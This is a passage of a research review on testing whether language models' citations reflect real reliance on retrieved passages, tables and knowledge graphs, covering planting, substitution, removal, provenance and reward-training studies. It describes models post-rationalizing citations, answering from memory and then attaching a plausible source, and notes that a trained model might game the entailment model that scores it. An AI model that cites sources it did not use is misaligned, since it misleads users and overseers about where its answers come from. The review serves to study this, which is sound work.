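These rates have no control condition. Khan and Bhuyan added one in September 2026, when they repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They planted the four consecutive words of a claim that had the most letters, and then ran the same context without those words. The attributable rate is the difference:

$$\text{Attributable} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

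In their main variant, they planted the words in a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited. This variant needs no extra control run, because deleting the planted words restores the original context exactly. Since the model always chose its most probable next word, it would then repeat its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that claim. The attributable rates were 14.0% on Natural Questions (52 of 371 claims), 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets draw on Wikipedia and the last on other web text.

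The control matters far more in another variant:

| Where the words went | Cited without the words | Cited with the words |
|---|---|---|
| A retrieved passage the answer had not cited | 0% | 2.9–14.8% |
| A passage brought in from another question | 0–0.9% | 2.2–10.8% |
| A passage the answer already cited for another sentence, counting a citation anywhere in the answer | 100% | 78.9–89.6% |

The rates of 79 to 90% in the last row are high because the testers chose passages that the answer already cited, not because post-rationalization was widespread. Every control answer cited those passages too, and planting the words lowered the rate. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the claim they had copied the words from, the attributable rates were 10.6 to 19.7%, though only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

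Wallat and colleagues' 55% does not have quite the same problem, because they looked for citations attached to the copied statement. Still, their rates are not directly comparable with those in Khan and Bhuyan's reproduction. On Natural Questions, which both studies used, planting the statement in a relevant but uncited passage gave 57% in the original study and 14.0% in the reproduction. The models differ greatly in size, and Wallat and colleagues appear to count only the reruns in which the old statement reappeared, whereas Khan and Bhuyan count every claim. Command R+, used in the original study, could also attach several citations to one statement, so it could add the altered passage and keep the original. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so their model had to drop the original source to cite the new one.

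Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding correct final answers. None of the agents clearly followed the planted words less often than the original model. R-Search followed them slightly more often on all four datasets, but the difference was clear only on RAGTruth, at 3.0 percentage points. The experiment could probably have detected a change of about seven points, but it could have missed smaller improvements. It also gave the agents fixed passages, although they had been trained to run their own searches.

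### What a moved citation shows

In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, the model correctly answers that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cites a passage about Ledger. The testers then add "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gives the same answer but now cites the cartoon, even though the passage about Ledger is still there.

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one citation in seven on the Wikipedia datasets is unfaithful, but the test doesn't support so strong a claim. Suppose one model gets Ledger's name from the passage about him, and another gets it from its training. Each writes its answer, then searches for a passage containing the same words to cite. Planting those words in another passage could change either model's citation. Yet the first model's original citation was faithful, if partly by luck, because its answer came from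 the passage it cited.

A third model might answer from memory and then cite the passage that best states the answer. Its citation would stay on the passage about Ledger, so it would pass the test even though it post-rationalized every time. The true share of post-rationalized citations could therefore be higher or lower than the 14.0%, which measures how easily a few matching words can redirect a citation.

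Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the altered passage could simply be following instructions. The prompt includes an instruction to answer using the numbered passages, and the altered passage does contain the planted words. They have not checked by hand how often this explanation fits.

Some evidence from a model's internals suggests that answering and citing can be separate processes. According to a summary by Abbas and colleagues, *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) found that a model generates citations using shallow heuristics that run in parallel with writing the answer. This finding comes from a single model with 8 billion parameters. If it holds for other models, testing how a model chooses citations may reveal little about where its answers come from.

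### Changing the facts in a passage

If the tester changed the actor's name in every passage of the Joker example, the first model would report the new name, and the other two would probably still answer "Heath Ledger". Abbas and colleagues used this substitution test to label claims as contextual or parametric. They ran it on 800 questions for each of six open models.

Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that could be labeled were parametric, depending on the model. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion). Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 15.7%, though it is smaller than the largest Qwen2.5 model. In the four larger models, 89 to 100% of parametric claims carried a citation, about the same share as for contextual claims, so the presence of a citation doesn't help distinguish the two.

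Part of this rate reflects how models react to the edit. When the testers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, 4.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's claims were parametric, compared with 8.2% for moves of 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for moves of 120 to 200 years. The size of the move cannot affect how the model produced its original answer. A model may rely on a passage when the date is plausible but fall back on memory when the date is absurd. Abbas and colleagues recognize that their test would label such a model's answer parametric. The smallest edits probably give the best estimate, though even they present the model with a false date.

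A model that can answer a question from memory may still rely on the passages it is given. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the edited passage in 191 of those. A tester who assumed that the model uses memory whenever it can answer correctly without documents would be wrong about most of these claims.

In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave both the passage's date and the one from its memory, and added that the source seemed wrong. The testers had not planned for such answers. Abbas and colleagues count them as contextual because they assert the passage's value, but human annotators often judged them parametric. The first half of such an answer depends on the passage, since a different date in the passage would change the date reported. But the model does not accept that date, so it is hard to say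 that its conclusion rests on the passage.

### Taking passages away

Removal tests avoid showing a model false facts. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) gave models five passages per question from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions usually need facts from more than one article. They then removed a passage, preferring one that the model said it had used and that the dataset listed as evidence. Removal lowered Qwen-3 8B's accuracy on 200 questions from 58.5% to 28.5%. Replacing the passage with a related one that lacked the evidence lowered accuracy to 27.0%, and duplicating the original passage left it unchanged. GPT-5.2's accuracy on 100 questions fell from 69% to 48% after removal.

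In a separate run without any passages, Qwen answered 22% of the questions correctly, from memory or by guessing. It answered 58% correctly with the full set, so most of its correct answers depended on the passages. This is stronger evidence of reliance than any support score, but it is an average across questions and doesn't identify which of the remaining correct answers came from memory and which came from the other four passages.

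Removing one passage at a time is misleading when facts are repeated, as the earlier example of two sufficient passages showed. In seven of 51 questions (13.7%), Jain and Vedam found that removing either of two supporting passages did no harm, but removing both did. These passages are better described as redundant than as jointly necessary, the term Jain and Vedam use, because removing either of two necessary passages would have done harm.

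In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent comparison of removal scores with human judgments. They studied System One models, which are language models adapted to choose among fixed answers without writing text. These models give each option a probability, so a removal test can detect changes too small to alter the answer. Cheng and colleagues compute the usual removal score from these probabilities instead of from repeated answers.

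*Jevidence* also introduces a faster method of the same name, which learns to predict removal scores from attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input. The paper compares both methods with evidence that people had marked for 3,279 questions. The faster method ranked a marked piece first more often than removal did on 20 of 24 models, even though it was trained only on removal scores.

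On the two models that Cheng and colleagues examined closely, removal's performance depended on the kind of question. It did almost as well on questions where deleting one marked piece lowered the probability by at least 0.05. It trailed by 20 to 42 percentage points on questions where the evidence was repeated, unmarked text also contained it, or the model did not need the document.

The faster method is clearly better for finding supporting text, but its advantage in the last group is a defect when checking reliance. If a model doesn't need the document to answer, a removal score near zero is correct, and a method that still highlights the passage a person would choose gives a plausible citation for an answer that came from elsewhere. The faster method also often finds evidence for the correct answer when the model has chosen a wrong one. Cheng and colleagues say they want evidence relevant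 to the question, not the text that influenced the model. Agreement with human markings measures support, so it cannot show which method tracks reliance better.

Abbas and colleagues compared removal directly with their substitution test. Scores from removing one passage at a time separated parametric from contextual claims only weakly, at 0.54 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They suggest that deleting a passage removes support for every possible answer at once, whereas replacing a value makes the passage conflict with the model's memory, so the answer has to follow one or the other. If that is right, the two tests measure different things, and a low removal score doesn't show that an answer would fail the substitution test.

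### Irrelevant and contradictory evidence

A tester can also replace everything the model retrieved. Chen and colleagues did this with a medical agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, that searches guidelines and research abstracts before answering multiple-choice questions. They trained three versions. The first only imitated good examples. The second did the same and then received rewards for correct answers. The third received the reward for a correct answer only if every claim in its explanation cited retrieved text that an entailment model judged to support it. They then replaced the retrieved text with text retrieved for other questions, or with a notice that the search had found nothing.

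| Training | Correct evidence | Evidence from other questions | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.64% | 61.25% | 57.88% |
| Reward for correct answers | 74.56% | 69.38% | 67.75% |
| Reward for correct answers with supported claims | 75.12% | 58.50% | 54.63% |

Replacing the evidence lowered the second version's accuracy by 5.18 percentage points and the third's by 16.62. The two were almost equally accurate with the correct evidence, so testing only with the correct evidence would not have shown this difference. The second version seems to have learned to answer largely without its search results.

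The sizes of these drops are less certain. The replacement runs used 800 questions, but the accuracies with correct evidence match the full-benchmark averages to the second decimal, so those accuracies may come from a different set of questions. A drop can also reflect how a model handles bad evidence. All three versions began as the same model, and it seems unlikely that the third had lost enough medical knowledge to explain its 54.63% without evidence. It may have become less likely to use the knowledge it kept, or more likely to answer wrongly when given irrelevant text.

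The third version's reward checked only support, yet its answers came to depend more on the evidence. Chen and colleagues report that 4.7% of its claims had no citation or were not supported by the cited text, against 31.8% for the second version. They call this the "fabrication rate", but it too measures support. They acknowledge that their training can enforce support but cannot guarantee that the evidence influenced the decision. The replacement test suggests that the evidence did influence decisions on average, but the testers replaced all of it at once, so the result does not show whether any particular citation had an effect.

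*EviScope* (Deswal, 2026) tested whether a model's behaviour changes appropriately as its evidence changes. Each of 40 questions appeared in four contexts. When the context included a supporting passage, either alone or among irrelevant ones, the model should answer and cite that passage. When the support was removed, it should decline to answer, and when a contradictory passage was added, it should report the conflict.

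With a plain prompt, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 3.5 Flash always declined to answer when the support was missing. Qwen reported 80% of the conflicts, Llama 70% and Gemini 95%. But Qwen handled all four contexts correctly for only 50% of the questions, Llama for 37.5% and Gemini for 85%. Asking the models to classify the evidence before answering made Qwen and Llama, the two smaller models, worse. Qwen then often reported a conflict when the support was missing, and Llama answered 77.5% of the questions that had contradictory passages.

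A model that declines to answer when the supporting passage is removed may not have relied on that passage when it was present. It could remember that the Sichuan earthquake happened in 2008, check whether any passage gives that year, and decline if none does. Its answer would then come from memory even when a passage supported it. Adding contradictory passages doesn't show reliance either, because the correct passage stays in the context and a model may notice the conflict however it arrived at its own answer. Deswal's test therefore checks whether a model responds appropriately to missing or conflicting evidence, which a user may care about as much as reliance. Gemini answered 5% of the conflicts as if there were none, but with only 40 questions that is two cases.

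### What is particular to prose

All these tests require someone to divide the evidence into pieces, and prose has no definite boundaries between them. If a passage reads "Ledger was an Australian actor. He played the Joker", deleting the first sentence also makes the second unclear, because "he" no longer refers to anyone. Cheng and colleagues used fixed rules to split documents into sentences, headings and similar units, and merged short neighbouring units in long documents to keep the total at 64 or fewer. Human annotators had marked their evidence with different boundaries, so a unit counted as a match if the overlap covered at least half of the shorter text. Splitting the same document differently would give different removal scores for the same answer.

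Titles cause a similar problem. Abbas and colleagues at first changed values in the body of a passage but not in its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could then give the year as 2029, and a model that answered "2016" might have read it in the title. The original value was still visible in a title or in the question for 31 to 95% of the cases they had labelled parametric (answered from memory), depending on the model. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates of parametric answers.

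Prose also repeats and rephrases facts, so a tester who changes someone's year of birth may miss a later remark that they turned 30 in 1992. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, built 99,094 altered passages by replacing every occurrence of a name or date with another of the same type. Their program discarded 43.3% of the original questions, most often because it did not recognize the answer as a name, date or number. Some of the passages it kept are so odd that a model may reject them for that reason alone. In one, "Amritsar" replaced "Chicago" throughout, so the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois" and the baseball team became the Amritsar White Sox.

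Answers also vary in wording, and the tester has to find the old claim in each new one. Khan and Bhuyan chose the sentence that shared the most words with the original, provided the overlap was at least 30%. Abbas and colleagues searched for the value itself, and once matched "1982" inside "1982-83". Such errors are rare in their data, but a word-matching rule can miss an answer that states the same fact in different words.

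The hardest problem is that models have often learned from the same text that testers use as evidence. Most of the questions in these experiments come from Wikipedia, which language models are trained on, so a correct answer may come from either the document or the model's memory. Khan and Bhuyan's lowest rate came from the dataset that uses other web text, but its answers are also longer, and they cannot tell which difference matters. Testers can rule out memory by using invented facts, like the depot's repair costs. But a test built only on invented facts would miss the failure that Wallat and colleagues set out to find, in which a model answers from memory and adds a citation afterwards.

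## How is reliance on tables tested?

A tester who deletes a sentence from a document has to decide where the sentence's content ends and which other sentences depend on it. Tables come already divided. Every cell has an address, its row and column, so a tester can change the North lorry's repair cost and leave every other cell as it was. People can also write many questions about tables as queries, which are exact instructions for a database program. In SQL, the most common query language, the depot question is:

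```sql
SELECT SUM(Cost) FROM costs
WHERE Site = 'North' AND Kind = 'repair';
```

Running this query on an altered table gives the new correct answer, so a substitution test always has a prediction to check. Database researchers have also found ways to work out from the query itself which data a result depends on, which they call the result's provenance.

### Working out what a result depends on

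*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes why-provenance from where-provenance. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced whether a result exists, and where-provenance is the locations from which the query extracted it. The total of 100 has no where-provenance in this sense, because no cell contains 100.

A simpler query might list the sites that had repairs. Either the van's repair or the lorry's repair would be enough to put North on the list. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, explain why-provenance through witnesses, which are sets of rows sufficient to produce a given result. North has two minimal witnesses here, the van row and the lorry row. An older notion, lineage, combines the two rows into one set of contributors, so it doesn't record that either row is sufficient alone. The same redundancy gave two passages removal scores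 of 0 when each was sufficient, but in a table the query shows the redundancy before any rows are removed.

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, go further and record how the rows combine. They give each row a label and calculate with the labels, writing + where rows are alternatives and · where the query needs them together. Let $v$ and $l$ stand for the rows with the North van's and lorry's repairs. North's place on the list then has the provenance $v + l$. Suppose a second table names each site's manager, and $m$ is the row for North. In a list of managers whose sites had repairs, North's manager has the provenance

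$$m \cdot v + m \cdot l$$

Deleting a row corresponds to setting its label to 0 in the formula. If the lorry row is deleted, $m \cdot v$ remains and the manager stays on the list, but if the row labelled $m$ is deleted, the formula becomes 0 and the manager drops off. The formula therefore predicts the outcome of every removal test on the query.

A plain list of contributing rows can't show whether a result survives when one of those rows is deleted. In one of Green and colleagues' examples, two results both come from rows $r$ and $s$, but their formulas are $2r^2 + rs$ and $2s^2 + rs$. Deleting $s$ leaves the first result in place and removes the second.

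Totals need more machinery. If labels attach only to rows, a total needs a separate entry for every combination of rows that might survive deletion, and the number of combinations doubles with each row. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, avoid this by attaching labels to the values as well. The depot total becomes

$$v \otimes 40 + l \otimes 60$$

where $\otimes$ ties a value to the row that contributes it. With both rows present, the total is 100. Setting $l$ to 0 leaves 40, and changing the lorry's cost from 60 to 80 gives 120. The South row has no term because the query's condition excludes it, so deleting it changes nothing.

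Whether the total depends on the South row is therefore determined by the edit. Deleting the row has no effect, but changing its site to "North" changes the total. Eight of the table's sixteen cells can change the total when edited alone: the site, kind and cost in both North repair rows, the site in the South row, and the kind in the fuel row. A list of the cells the answer depends on is incomplete unless it specifies the edits.

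Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, turn this kind of dependence into a score. A row is a counterfactual cause of a result if deleting it removes the result. It is an actual cause if it becomes a counterfactual cause once certain other rows have gone. Those other rows form a contingency set, $\Gamma$, and the row's responsibility depends on the size of the smallest one:

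$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + \min|\Gamma|}$$

Each repair row has a responsibility of one half for North's place on the list of sites with repairs, because one other row has to be deleted before deleting this one removes North. If ten rows were each enough to produce the result, each would have a responsibility of one tenth. Shapley values are the same in these cases. They differ when a result needs two rows together, as with a manager whose site had a single repair. Each row then has a responsibility of 1, because deleting either removes the result, but a Shapley value of one half.

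### Rows that are missing

If someone adds a North repair of 10 to the table, the correct total becomes 110. The old answer of 100 is now wrong, even though the cells containing 40 and 60 haven't changed and a citation of them is still accurate. The old total depended on there being no other North repairs, but $v \otimes 40 + l \otimes 60$ has no term for absent rows.

The theory of causes for query results began with queries that avoid this problem. *Causes for Query Answers from Databases* (2016) notes that the definition applies to monotone queries, whose set of answers can only grow as rows are added. The query that lists sites with repairs is monotone, because a new row can add a site but can't remove North. A total is not monotone, because the new repair of 10 replaces the answer 100 with 110. The same repair would change a count of North repairs from two to three. The highest North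 repair cost would stay at 60 after the new repair of 10, but a repair of 75 would replace it. Deleting the van row would leave the highest cost at 60, so a removal test finds only the 60 and misses that the answer also depends on no other cost being higher.

Meliou and colleagues allow for missing rows when a result is absent, such as a student who isn't on the Dean's list. A missing row is a cause of the absence if adding it would produce the result, possibly after adding other missing rows. But someone first has to specify which rows might have been there. An auditor has the same difficulty with unrecorded repairs, because checking recorded repairs against invoices won't reveal them.

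A tester who controls the table can add a row. If a model calculated the depot total correctly, a new North repair of 10 should change its answer to 110, while a new South repair of 10 should leave it at 100. This insertion test checks whether the model considered the whole table, which citations of individual cells can't establish.

### The right rows from the wrong query

Provenance shows which cells the correct answer depends on, given the correct query. A model that reads a table and writes an answer doesn't run a query, so it may have used other cells. For example, the clerk who added 70 and 30 reported the correct total, but its provenance is the two North repair rows, which the clerk never added.

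Developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by having the model write a query and letting a database run it. The figure then certainly comes from the rows that the query selected. It remains open why the model wrote that query. Three different conditions after `WHERE` all give 100 on the depot table:

| Change to the table | `Site = 'North' AND Kind = 'repair'` | `Site = 'South' OR Kind = 'fuel'` | `Vehicle IS NOT NULL AND Cost < 65` |
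|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| North lorry's repair costs 80 | 120 | 100 | 40 |
| South row deleted | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| North van repair of 10 added | 110 | 100 | 110 |
| South row's site becomes North | 170 | 30 | 100 |

The middle condition is the clerk's mistake, and its provenance reveals the error immediately. The condition on the right is harder to catch because it selects the same two rows as the correct one. It therefore has the same provenance, and deleting any combination of rows affects both totals equally. Changing the lorry's cost to 80 reveals the error. So does adding a South van repair of 10, which raises this condition's total to 110 but leaves the correct total at 100. Substitution and insertion tests on tables can therefore find errors that no removal of rows would reveal.

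A query can also be wrong because it doesn't match what the user meant. In Meliou and colleagues' main example, a user interested in Tim Burton's films asks a film database for the genres of all films by directors called Burton, and is surprised to see "Musical". Three directors named Burton made musicals. Tim Burton's only musical, *Sweeney Todd*, has a responsibility of 1/3, because the other two directors must be removed from the database before the result depends on it. The three directors also score 1/3 each, which alerts the user that the name is ambiguous. *Manon Lescaut*, one of Humphrey Burton's three musicals, scores only 1/5. All these rows contributed to the result, but most of them have nothing to do with Tim Burton.

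A model can also rely on memory when it writes a query. Suppose a user asks for the players at Spanish clubs, and the model writes a query that names Real Madrid and Barcelona because it learned in training that they are Spanish. The database will return players from the table, but the model didn't use the table to choose the clubs. If the table put Real Madrid in another country, the query would still select its players.

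Some differences in how queries work do not affect their output. Cheney and colleagues describe a query that matches a table of travel agencies with a table of tours and returns the name "HarborCruz", which appears in both. One version copies the name from the agencies table and another copies it from the tours table, but both return the same results on every possible database. Changing either name breaks the match and removes the result, so editing one cell cannot show which one the query copied, and a model that cites either cell has cited the evidence correctly.

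### Football facts that conflict with memory

The depot is invented, but most tables that people ask models about contain facts that the models may have learned in training. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, test how models handle such tables. Their benchmark, ContraTable, is built from a football database. They made a second version of the database in which many facts are false. Countries have different capitals and continents, clubs have different stadiums and home countries, and players have different citizenships, birth dates and heights. The identifiers, the links between tables, and the records of transfers and games stay the same.

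They wrote 214 question templates and used each one on both databases, in three levels of difficulty:

- Level 1 (61 questions) needs one row of one table, for example to find a player's height.
- Level 2 (79 questions) needs several tables, for example to go from a player to the country of citizenship and then to that country's capital.
- Level 3 (74 questions) also requires working out which rows matter, often by date, or comparing and counting them.

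Each model received table extracts as comma-separated text, which always included the rows needed for the answer, along with other rows as distractors. The prompt instructed the model to use only these tables, without indicating whether they were real or altered. Another model, GPT-4o, judged each answer and its short explanation against the correct answer. Wang and Liu treat the drop in accuracy from the original database to the altered one as the main sign that a model is relying on memory.

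GPT-5.4-Mini's drop was 0 points at level 1, 10.13 at level 2 and 18.92 at level 3, which amounts to none, eight and fourteen questions. Six of the ten models show how much the pattern varies:

| Model | Level 1: original → altered (%) | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4 → 100.0 | 94.9 → 88.6 | 94.6 → 89.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100.0 → 100.0 | 94.9 → 84.8 | 77.0 → 58.1 |
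| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4 → 96.7 | 89.9 → 69.6 | 66.2 → 55.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 96.7 → 98.4 | 92.4 → 72.2 | 59.5 → 44.6 |
| Gemma-4-E2B-it | 91.8 → 86.9 | 74.7 → 43.0 | 45.9 → 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5 → 68.9 | 78.5 → 35.4 | 40.5 → 31.1 |

The level 1 results are good evidence of reliance. GPT-5.4-Mini got all 61 altered questions right, which it could hardly have done without reading the table. It was not told that the facts were false, so it probably reads the table for simple lookups in the original database too.

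Wang and Liu's results give weaker support than they suggest for their conclusion that models fall back on familiar facts more as the reasoning gets harder. GPT-5.4-Mini is the only one of the ten models whose accuracy drop grows both from level 1 to level 2 and from level 2 to level 3. For seven models, the drop is smaller at level 3 than at level 2. Wang and Liu correctly point out that weak models have less accuracy to lose on hard questions, but Gemini starts level 3 at 94.6% and still loses slightly less than at level 2. Level 3 questions may also draw more on transfers and games, which are the same in both databases.

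A drop could also occur without any reliance on memory, if the model made the clerk's error of taking an answer from the wrong part of the table. Many players have the same nationality as their club, so a model that looks up the club's country when the question is about the player's citizenship will often be right by luck on the original database. If the alterations broke that match, the same mistake would produce a wrong answer. This error would also affect level 2 more than level 1, because following links between tables gives a model more chances to pick the wrong row.

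The paired questions may also differ in difficulty, because Wang and Liu filled in each template separately for each database, so the two versions need not concern the same player or club. False facts may disrupt a model's reading, as implausible dates seemed to do in Abbas and colleagues' experiments on documents. The scoring could also add to the drop if GPT-4o marks a response wrong when it reports the altered value correctly but adds in its explanation that the real value is different.

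Wang and Liu read the models' explanations for answers that changed and found that these often cited real-world knowledge, so memory probably accounts for some of the drop. They don't report how often this happened. They plan to ask the questions without any tables, to see which ones the models can answer from memory, and to check whether the wrong answers match the original database. A model that relies on memory should give the real capital, whereas one that reads the wrong row should give some other value from the altered table. All ten models are small or inexpensive, and the strongest models of late 2026 might do much better.

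### Finding cells for a finished answer

Other researchers work on citing cells automatically. *TRACEBACK* (Anvekar, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a table, a question and an answer, and looks for the "minimal yet sufficient" set of cells that supports the answer. The system picks out the relevant columns, filters the rows, splits the question into smaller ones, finds the cells for each, and links those cells to phrases in the answer.

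The supporting cells include some that never appear in the answer. If the answer gives an event's duration as 50 seconds, the system should cite the start and end times. In another example, the question is which renewable energy source is the most efficient among those that cost at most 50 per megawatt-hour and have a scalability of at least 3. The answer is wind power, which is 30–45% efficient, and the supporting cells include its cost and scalability as well as its efficiency.

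A minimal set is hard to define for a question like this. The wind row alone isn't enough to show that wind is the best. Hydropower is far more efficient, at 70–90%, and ranks below wind only because it costs 40–70. A sufficient set would therefore have to include hydropower's cost and enough about the other sources to rule them out. Treating that set as sufficient would also require assuming that the table has no further rows. Anvekar and colleagues leave fuller treatment of aggregation to future work.

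They evaluated the system against cells that people had marked for about 1,500 questions. Precision is the share of cited cells that people had also marked, and recall is the share of marked cells that the system cited:

| Source of the tables | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ToTTo (Wikipedia) | 74.20 | 67.05 |
| FetaQA (Wikipedia) | 89.81 | 78.84 |
| AITQA (airlines' annual reports) | 52.37 | 95.22 |

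On both Wikipedia datasets, these scores are well above those of the four other methods tested. Marking the right cells is difficult even for people. Anvekar and colleagues inspected an earlier benchmark's labels and found errors in 21.7% of a ToTTo sample and 55.3% of a FetaQA sample. In one case, the labels for a question about an actress's role as Cathy included cells from *Pizza*, a film in which she played someone else.

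None of this measures reliance. Given the depot question and the answer 100, a perfect version of the system would cite the North repair costs even if the answer came from the clerk or was a model's guess. The ToTTo questions have no answering process to investigate, because the "answers" are existing descriptions of tables and a language model wrote the questions afterwards.

One of the rival methods, based on a toolkit called Inseq, comes closer to measuring reliance because it uses a model's gradients and attention to estimate which parts of the input influenced the model. Against the human labels for ToTTo, its precision was 42.70% and its recall was 53.80%. The low scores may mean that the method estimates influence badly, or that the model used cells other than the ones people had marked. As in Cheng and colleagues' comparison on documents, human labels aren't enough to determine which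 explanation is right.

Anvekar and colleagues also offer FairScore, which evaluates citations without human labels. It turns the cited cells and the answer into short factual statements and has a language model check which ones match. The score depends only on the answer and the cited cells, not on how the model arrived at the answer.

### Rewarding a model for supported steps

*RSAT* (Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, 2026) trains a model to write a series of reasoning steps, cite the row and column of the cells that support each step, and then state its answer. For the depot question, the model might write that the North van's repair cost 40, cite that cell, do the same for the lorry, and answer 100.

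Training has two stages. The model first imitates 1,000 examples written by Claude Opus 4.5. It then practises on further questions and receives rewards for correct answers, valid cell addresses, few citations per step, and "faithfulness". To measure faithfulness, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy join up the values of the cited cells and use an entailment model to estimate how likely the step is to follow from them. The score is the average over all steps:

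$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{cited cells of step } k \text{ entail step } k)$$

Across six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this score averaged 0.224 after imitation training and 0.826 after training with the rewards. The largest Qwen model rose from 0.234 to 0.977, and the smallest Llama model from 0.192 to 0.480.

The formula measures how well the cited cells support each step. It doesn't test whether the model took the step from those cells, or whether the final answer came from the steps. For example, the clerk could add 70 and 30, then write the two correct statements about North repairs, each following from the correct cells it cites, and still report 100.

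One of Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy's own experiments suggests that the answers don't depend much on what the models cite. They trained two models again without the faithfulness reward and scored the answers by F1, which here measures the overlap in words with the correct answer:

| Model and training | Faithfulness | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, imitation only | 0.234 | 0.576 |
| Qwen 7B, all rewards | 0.977 | 0.619 |
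| Qwen 7B, no faithfulness reward | 0.117 | 0.635 |
| Llama 8B, imitation only | 0.288 | 0.555 |
| Llama 8B, all rewards | 0.972 | 0.647 |
| Llama 8B, no faithfulness reward | 0.031 | 0.638 |

Without that reward, the citations became what they call "essentially random", but the answers were about as good. These models must have reached their correct answers in a way their citations didn't reflect. The fully trained models may reach their answers the same way and merely cite better cells, or they may have learned to work from the cells they cite. The scores are compatible with both possibilities.

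Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy acknowledge a weakness in using the same entailment model for both the reward and the evaluation. The trained model might learn to write steps that score well with this entailment model in particular. They give two reasons for thinking the improvement is real. The first is that faithfulness collapses without its reward, but a score that the model had learned to exploit would collapse too. The second is that answers improved along with faithfulness, but the table above shows that answers improved over imitation about as much without the faithfulness reward. They say that human evaluation is still needed, and it would show whether the cited cells support the steps.

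Human evaluation of the finished text wouldn't establish reliance either. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy also conclude that models must cite while they reason, because asking small models to add citations afterwards worked badly. Only 12.7% of those outputs followed the required format, and most of the failures were empty or badly formatted. This shows that small models struggle to add citations afterwards, but a citation written alongside a step can still be a post-rationalization, since the model may have settled on the answer before writing the step.

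None of their six measures involves changing a table, though the cell addresses would make this easy. A tester could change a cited cost from 60 to 75 and have the model write its steps again. If the new step gives 75 but the answer stays at 100, the model has cited the new cost without updating its answer to match. If the model passes, the tester could add an uncited North repair of 10 to see whether it also checks the remaining rows.

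## How is reliance on graphs tested?

The lorry's repair is recorded in one row of the depot table but takes two edges in the graph. Each edge is a subject-relation-object triple, and a knowledge graph is a collection of these triples, often a very large one. Two of the experiments below use facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that volunteers edit.

In the depot graph, one path leads from North through the lorry to 60. If a tester deletes the edge from North to the lorry, the total drops from 100 to 40. The lorry's cost is still in the graph but is no longer connected to North. Deleting the edge from the lorry to 60 also leaves 40. Neither edge is enough without the other, so it is natural to cite the whole path.

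Now suppose the graph also records which fleet the lorry belongs to:

```
North --operates--> North lorry --repair cost--> 60
North --runs--> Fleet A --includes--> North lorry
```

Deleting the "operates" edge no longer changes the answer, because the fleet still connects the lorry to North. To bring the total down to 40 by disconnecting the lorry from North, the tester has to delete an edge on each route between them. Deleting only the edge from the lorry to 60 still gives 40, because that edge has no substitute. Part of a path can therefore be redundant while the rest is not. By Menger's theorem, the smallest number of edge deletions needed to separate two things equals the largest number of routes between them that share no edge.

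A model can also guess from the name "North lorry" that the lorry belongs to North, even after the tester has deleted every edge between them. The tester should call the lorry something like "lorry 7" in both versions of the graph.

### Replacing the answer path and its surroundings

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 125 questions about Wikidata. In most experiments, the prompt contained 50 triples. Each question came with a database query known to return the correct answer, which Canedo used to find the answer path, meaning the triples the query passes through. The other triples were true facts about nearby things. Scores are word-overlap F1, from 0 to 1.

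An answer path in this sense averages 23 triples, partly because many questions have several answers, and is rarely a short chain. Of the 43 questions whose queries use three or more relations, only 11 follow a single chain. Another 10 place several conditions on one thing, and most of the rest follow the same relation repeatedly.

Canedo first kept the answer path and replaced all the other triples with triples from an unrelated question. F1 changed by only 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.019 to 0.031. It also barely changed on the 48 questions that the models could not answer without a graph, so memory doesn't explain the result. The experiment covered four of the six models, and only about half the triples changed because the path took up nearly half the prompt. Even so, the experiment works well as a control, because it shows how little the answers change when many triples outside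 the answer path are replaced.

Replacing the whole graph with another question's graph had a much larger effect:

| Evidence in the prompt | Told to use only the supplied facts | Free to use other knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct graph | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Another question's graph | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| No graph | 0.035 | 0.299 |

The bottom row gives a possible explanation other than reliance for the drop from 0.579 to 0.005. Without a graph, the models scored 0.299 when they could answer from memory and 0.035 when the prompt restricted them to supplied facts, so the restriction evidently stopped them from giving answers they remembered. With a graph, a model that remembers an answer could look for it there and decline to answer if it is missing. Deswal's test left the same possibility open for documents.

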